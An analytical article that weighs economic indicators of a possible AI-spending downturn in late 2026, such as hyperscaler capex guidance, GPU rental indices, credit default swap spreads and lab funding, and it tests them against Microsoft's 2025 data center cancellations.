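Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI spending will contract next year. If large layoffs happen in 80% of contractions and 60% of other years, seeing them raises that chance only to 25%. If two hyperscalers cut their spending plans in the same quarter in 60% of contractions but only 5% of other years, seeing those cuts raises it from 20% to 75%. These percentages are invented, because there have been too few AI downturns to measure the real ones.

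Indicators that respond to the same news also shouldn't count separately. CoreWeave's shares, bonds and default insurance can all move on one bad report.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it moves | What it points to | Usual false alarm | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex guidance | Planned spending on chips and data centers | 3–12 months ahead | Slowdown if growth stops, contraction if several cut | Late deliveries | $720–740 billion for 2026 |
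| Chip rents | Price of compute | Weeks | Slowdown, or exits by neoclouds | New chips arriving | B300 down 24% from October peak |
| Credit spreads | Cost of borrowing for data centers | Weeks to months | Exits by neoclouds, then less compute for labs | Investors hedging other loans | Oracle 2.88%, CoreWeave over 10% (October) |
| Funding rounds | New cash for labs | 6–18 months before cash runs out | Consolidation or exits | Disagreement over price | OpenAI's round cut to $20 billion; Anthropic raised $117.6 billion |
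| Revenue against target | Money from customers | One or two quarters before budget cuts | Slowdown | Customers switching labs | OpenAI about 20% short |
| Cancelled compute contracts | Future capacity | Up to two years | Longer release gaps | Another company takes the capacity | Anthropic giving up 50,000 older chips |
| Training compute of new models | Size of training runs | Late, often a year after the decision | Longer release gaps | More use of post-training | OpenAI's largest run yet, released in September |
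| Job postings | Hiring plans | 1–3 months | Exits if research hiring stops | Change of strategy | Fast growth in sales roles (March) |
| Layoffs | Staff cuts | Late | Exits | Reorganization | Meta cancelled a round in August |
| Merger filings | Large acquisitions | Late | Consolidation | Deals made from strength | Cohere and Aleph Alpha awaiting approval (September) |

Capex guidance is the best of these indicators, but quarterly figures are better to watch than yearly totals, which can keep rising after quarterly spending stops growing. The four largest hyperscalers' plans imply that they will spend about $215 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. If they then spent $215 billion in every quarter of 2027, the yearly total would still rise by 18%, to $860 billion. It would fall only if their average quarterly spending dropped more than 15% below $215 billion.

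Job postings can give an early warning, because a company can stop advertising research jobs months before it lays anyone off. In March, Epoch AI found that frontier companies' postings for sales and related jobs ("go-to-market" roles) were increasing fast. A lab short of money might also hire salespeople before researchers, but labs' revenue was growing so fast in March that expansion is the more likely explanation. Research postings falling while sales postings held steady would be a clearer warning.

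Merger filings are of limited use as an indicator. US agencies keep them confidential, so outsiders usually learn about a deal from the companies or the press, and licence-and-hire deals may not require a filing.

### How chip rents are measured

A chip rent is the price of using one AI chip for an hour. Most rentals are private deals, so companies that publish rental indexes have to collect prices from scattered sources, and their methods can give very different results.

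One method uses advertised prices. The draft method in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) works like this:

1. Every hour, collect on-demand prices for Nvidia's H100 chip from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, leaving out the hyperscalers.
2. Drop any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted price, or is more than 60% away from the median.
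3. Average the remaining prices, limiting the weight of any one provider to about 25%.

The second step removes mistakes, but it could also hide the start of a price war. If a provider at the median cut its price by 35% overnight, the index would exclude it until its price was within 30% of the median again, which might not happen until rivals cut theirs too.

Advertised prices also tend to change late. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers usually keep their on-demand price fixed while the share of chips in use varies, and change it only when too many chips are idle or nearly all are taken. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rentals, therefore surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month. It considers one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage because they capture demand from smaller customers and large buyers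 who need extra chips.

The choice of price measure mattered a lot last winter, when someone who watched only SemiAnalysis' broad H100 index would have missed a shortage. The price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the index barely changing, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same months, the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35, and on-demand H100s sold out.

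Prices from completed deals avoid some of these problems. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The investor Tunguz (2026) thinks short-term market rents change about 90 days before contract prices do, but his data covered only about eight months, so that interval is uncertain.

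Contract length also makes a large difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data center companies earn per megawatt of capacity. The last column below converts those figures to hourly rents, assuming about 480 chips per megawatt, which follows from SemiAnalysis' figures for Nvidia's GB300 systems.

| Contract | Revenue per megawatt each year | Rough rent per chip-hour |
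|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years (IREN) | Over $20 million | Over $4.70 |
| 5 years (several companies) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

A neocloud that moved its customers from short contracts to five-year ones would report less than half as much revenue per chip, even if demand hadn't changed. Its income would also be much safer, so lenders might welcome the change.

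On December 1, S&P Global began publishing daily rental prices for Nvidia chips, which should make some comparisons easier. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that the prices cover four chips, from the H100 to the newer B300, with separate prices for on-demand use and for cheaper use that the provider can interrupt. S&P Global gives each price per hour and per million tokens of output. The per-token price matters because better software can lower it while the hourly rent stays the same.

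### Why rents fall

Falling chip rents can mean that customers want less compute or that providers have more to sell. The number of chips in use helps distinguish between these causes.

| | Chips in use rise | Chips in use fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rents fall | New supply | Weak demand |
| Rents rise | Strong demand | Providers hold back supply |

Total use is a better guide here than the percentage of chips in use. If a provider doubles its chips and rents out 50% more than before, the percentage in use falls even though its business has grown.

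SemiAnalysis' broad index of H100 rental prices fell by 58% between late 2023 and November 2025, from $6.62 to $2.80, while spending on AI grew very fast. Newer chips and more competition between providers can explain the fall without any drop in demand.

Rising rents don't rule out a downturn either. Part of the increase in early 2026 came from server makers raising their prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new data centers. If a credit shortage kept neoclouds from borrowing to build, the owners of existing chips might also be able to charge more for a while.

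The evidence from this autumn is mixed. In an article on SpaceX's chip rentals, Parekh reports that an index of completed deals from Ornn, which tracks chip rents, had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of newer Nvidia chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers already paid.

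New supply can explain much of this. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which could leave more chips for American customers. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, which would be hard to explain if demand had collapsed.

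There are also signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. Brokers' accounts in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggest that some AI startups rented too many servers. But SemiAnalysis also heard of customers subletting chips in the spring, when chips were so scarce that subletting could be profitable. Subletting at a loss would be much better evidence of weak demand.

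### How credit spreads are measured

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe borrower, usually the US government. A credit default swap is insurance against a company's default. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to pay its debts. Oracle's fee reached a record 288 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in mid-October, or $2.88 a year to insure $100 of its bonds, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026).

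A rough formula turns the fee into a chance of default:

yearly chance of default = yearly fee ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

Traders commonly assume that lenders would lose 60%.

| Company | Fee in mid-October | Implied yearly chance of default | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2.88% | 4.8% | About 20% |
| SoftBank | 4.24% | 7.1% | About 30% |
| CoreWeave | 10.38% | 17.3% | About 60% |

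These chances are probably too high, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. They also depend on how much lenders are assumed to lose. If CoreWeave's lenders would lose everything, the same fee would imply a yearly chance of only about 10%.

CoreWeave's figures are still serious. The fee for insuring its debt against default peaked above 1,140 basis points. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) quotes an S&P Global analyst who said that 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, and a week later Parekh reported that its bond yields had passed 15%.

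Borrowing at 15% would make many new data centers unprofitable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts the cost of one megawatt at about $50 million. Repaying that over five years takes $10 million a year, and interest adds $7.5 million in the first year. Most of the five-year contracts in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison pay less per megawatt than that $17.5 million, which doesn't include electricity or staff. A neocloud could still borrow more cheaply against a contract with a strong customer, so these bond yields are a warning only about its weakest source of credit.

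As with rents, a wider spread can have several causes. A company's spread can widen because it is borrowing more, even if its business is doing well, or because investors are buying insurance against its default. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) found that investors were buying this insurance on Oracle and CoreWeave. Some investors may hold data center loans that they can't insure directly, and insure against an Oracle default as the closest substitute. Comparing the spread with those of companies outside AI helps, since interest rates or a recession could widen them all.

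Guarantees can also hide a tenant's financial trouble. By the end of its July quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers. Some of these promise to pay the landlord if a tenant defaults, so lenders may charge a weak tenant's landlord a low rate. Stable prices for those loans would then reflect Nvidia's finances more than the tenant's. The price of insuring Nvidia's own debt also reached a record in October, though insuring Oracle's debt cost far more.

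### The pattern for each path

In a slowdown without exits, capex would keep growing, but more slowly. Chip rental prices would fall gradually as new chips arrived, and total use would rise. Weak borrowers would pay more for credit but could still get it. Labs would keep growing but miss ambitious revenue targets. Hyperscaler capex guidance for 2027 below 2026 spending would rule out this path, as would a frontier lab giving up pretraining.

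Before the gaps between releases grew longer, labs would cancel or postpone training capacity, move chips to inference, and advertise fewer research jobs. Later, new models would stop using much more training compute than older ones. Outsiders usually have to estimate that compute, so they may not know until well after the release. A lab that kept releasing new, larger base models on its old schedule would not be on this path, but one that only made frequent updates to an old base model could be.

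Consolidation requires weak labs and buyers who still have money. Small labs would fail to raise new rounds, or accept much lower valuations, while hyperscalers or chipmakers bid for them. Merger filings and licence-and-hire deals would then increase. If small labs could still raise money on good terms, they would have little reason to sell. If the buyers were also cutting costs, a wave of exits would be more likely.

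Before a wave of exits, several labs would fail both to raise money and to find a buyer. Large companies as well as small ones would largely stop hiring researchers, and chip rental prices would fall along with the number of chips in use. Neoclouds might default on their debts, leaving labs with less capacity. One bankruptcy isn't enough to establish this path, and competing offers for struggling labs, or quick job offers for their researchers, would count strongly against it.

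### Microsoft's cancelled data centers in 2025

In February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity. A month later, they said it had also dropped projects that would have used about 2 gigawatts. Many people saw this as a sign that the AI boom was starting to end. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt raised his estimate of the chance of a crash on February 27, citing the cancellations. He raised it again in March, partly because of a cut of at least 14% in Microsoft's planned expansion.

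AI spending then rose sharply. The four largest hyperscalers' capital spending was about two thirds higher in 2025 than in 2024. Microsoft's dipped from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the next quarter, but reached $34.9 billion by the third quarter of 2025.

TD Cowen attributed much of the pullback to Microsoft's decision not to host more of OpenAI's training. OpenAI was finding capacity elsewhere, including at Oracle and CoreWeave, and Google and Meta took some of the space that Microsoft gave up. Microsoft's cancellations were therefore weak evidence about total demand.

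The table of indicators would have been confusing that March. Besides the cancelled contracts, SemiAnalysis' H100 index had fallen from $3.91 to $3.60 in a quarter, and CoreWeave raised only about $1.5 billion in its IPO after seeking up to $2.7 billion. Someone who only counted warnings might well have predicted a downturn.

Capex guidance suggested the opposite. In January and February, the four hyperscalers had announced plans to spend about $320 billion in 2025, and Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion in its fiscal year. At the end of March, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. Giving more weight to spending plans and new funding would have led to the right answer. But this is only one case, and it's easy to choose the right weights afterwards. Guidance could also fail in a sudden credit crisis, when companies might abandon plans they had announced weeks earlier.

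### Readings in early December 2026

The biggest conflict among the indicators now is between those for the hyperscalers and those for the neoclouds. The hyperscalers haven't announced a general cut in spending, but credit investors treated CoreWeave as a company in distress in October. That was before the worst of the sell-off, so its credit may have weakened further. Deutscher reports that shares of two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, each fell 11% on December 4. Both sets of indicators could be accurate, because the hyperscalers have profits from other businesses and the neoclouds mostly don't.

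The indicators from the labs also conflict. OpenAI missed its revenue target and cut the size of its funding round, but Anthropic's revenue grew quickly and its share sale broke records. OpenAI's shortfall may be slightly exaggerated. Its annualized revenue is partly calculated by projecting recent usage over a full year, so a quiet holiday week at the end of November could have lowered the figure. That wouldn't explain why the figure was already flat in October.

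Anthropic is also giving back chips while promising to pay for many more. According to Parekh, it won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which is offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. At that price they would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, only 3% of the $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations falling due in the year from September 30. Anthropic is probably replacing older chips with newer ones. Judging by the Microsoft case, the next thing to watch is whether new tenants take the chips. If SpaceX quickly rents them out near its asking price, Anthropic's decision is weak evidence about demand. Chips sitting idle through the spring would be a much worse sign.

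Even rents for similar chips have moved in opposite directions. In the week to November 28, B200 rents rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and B300 rents fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A general drop in demand should have lowered both. If Tunguz is right that rents lead contract prices by 90 days, the B300's fall since mid-October should start to show in contract prices in January.

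Together these readings fit a slowdown, although the neoclouds' debts could turn it into something worse. There is little sign of a wave of exits. Large companies were still bidding for small labs in October, and Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in December. Those bids could be early consolidation, but buyers were offering high prices, and most of the sellers weren't obviously desperate. It is too soon to rule out longer gaps between releases, because this autumn's models were built with money that labs raised and spent months ago.

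The next major indicator should come in late January and early February, when Alphabet, Amazon and Meta usually give their first full spending plans for the year. If their plans and Microsoft's for 2027 total much less than $860 billion, quarterly spending will probably have to fall from its current level.
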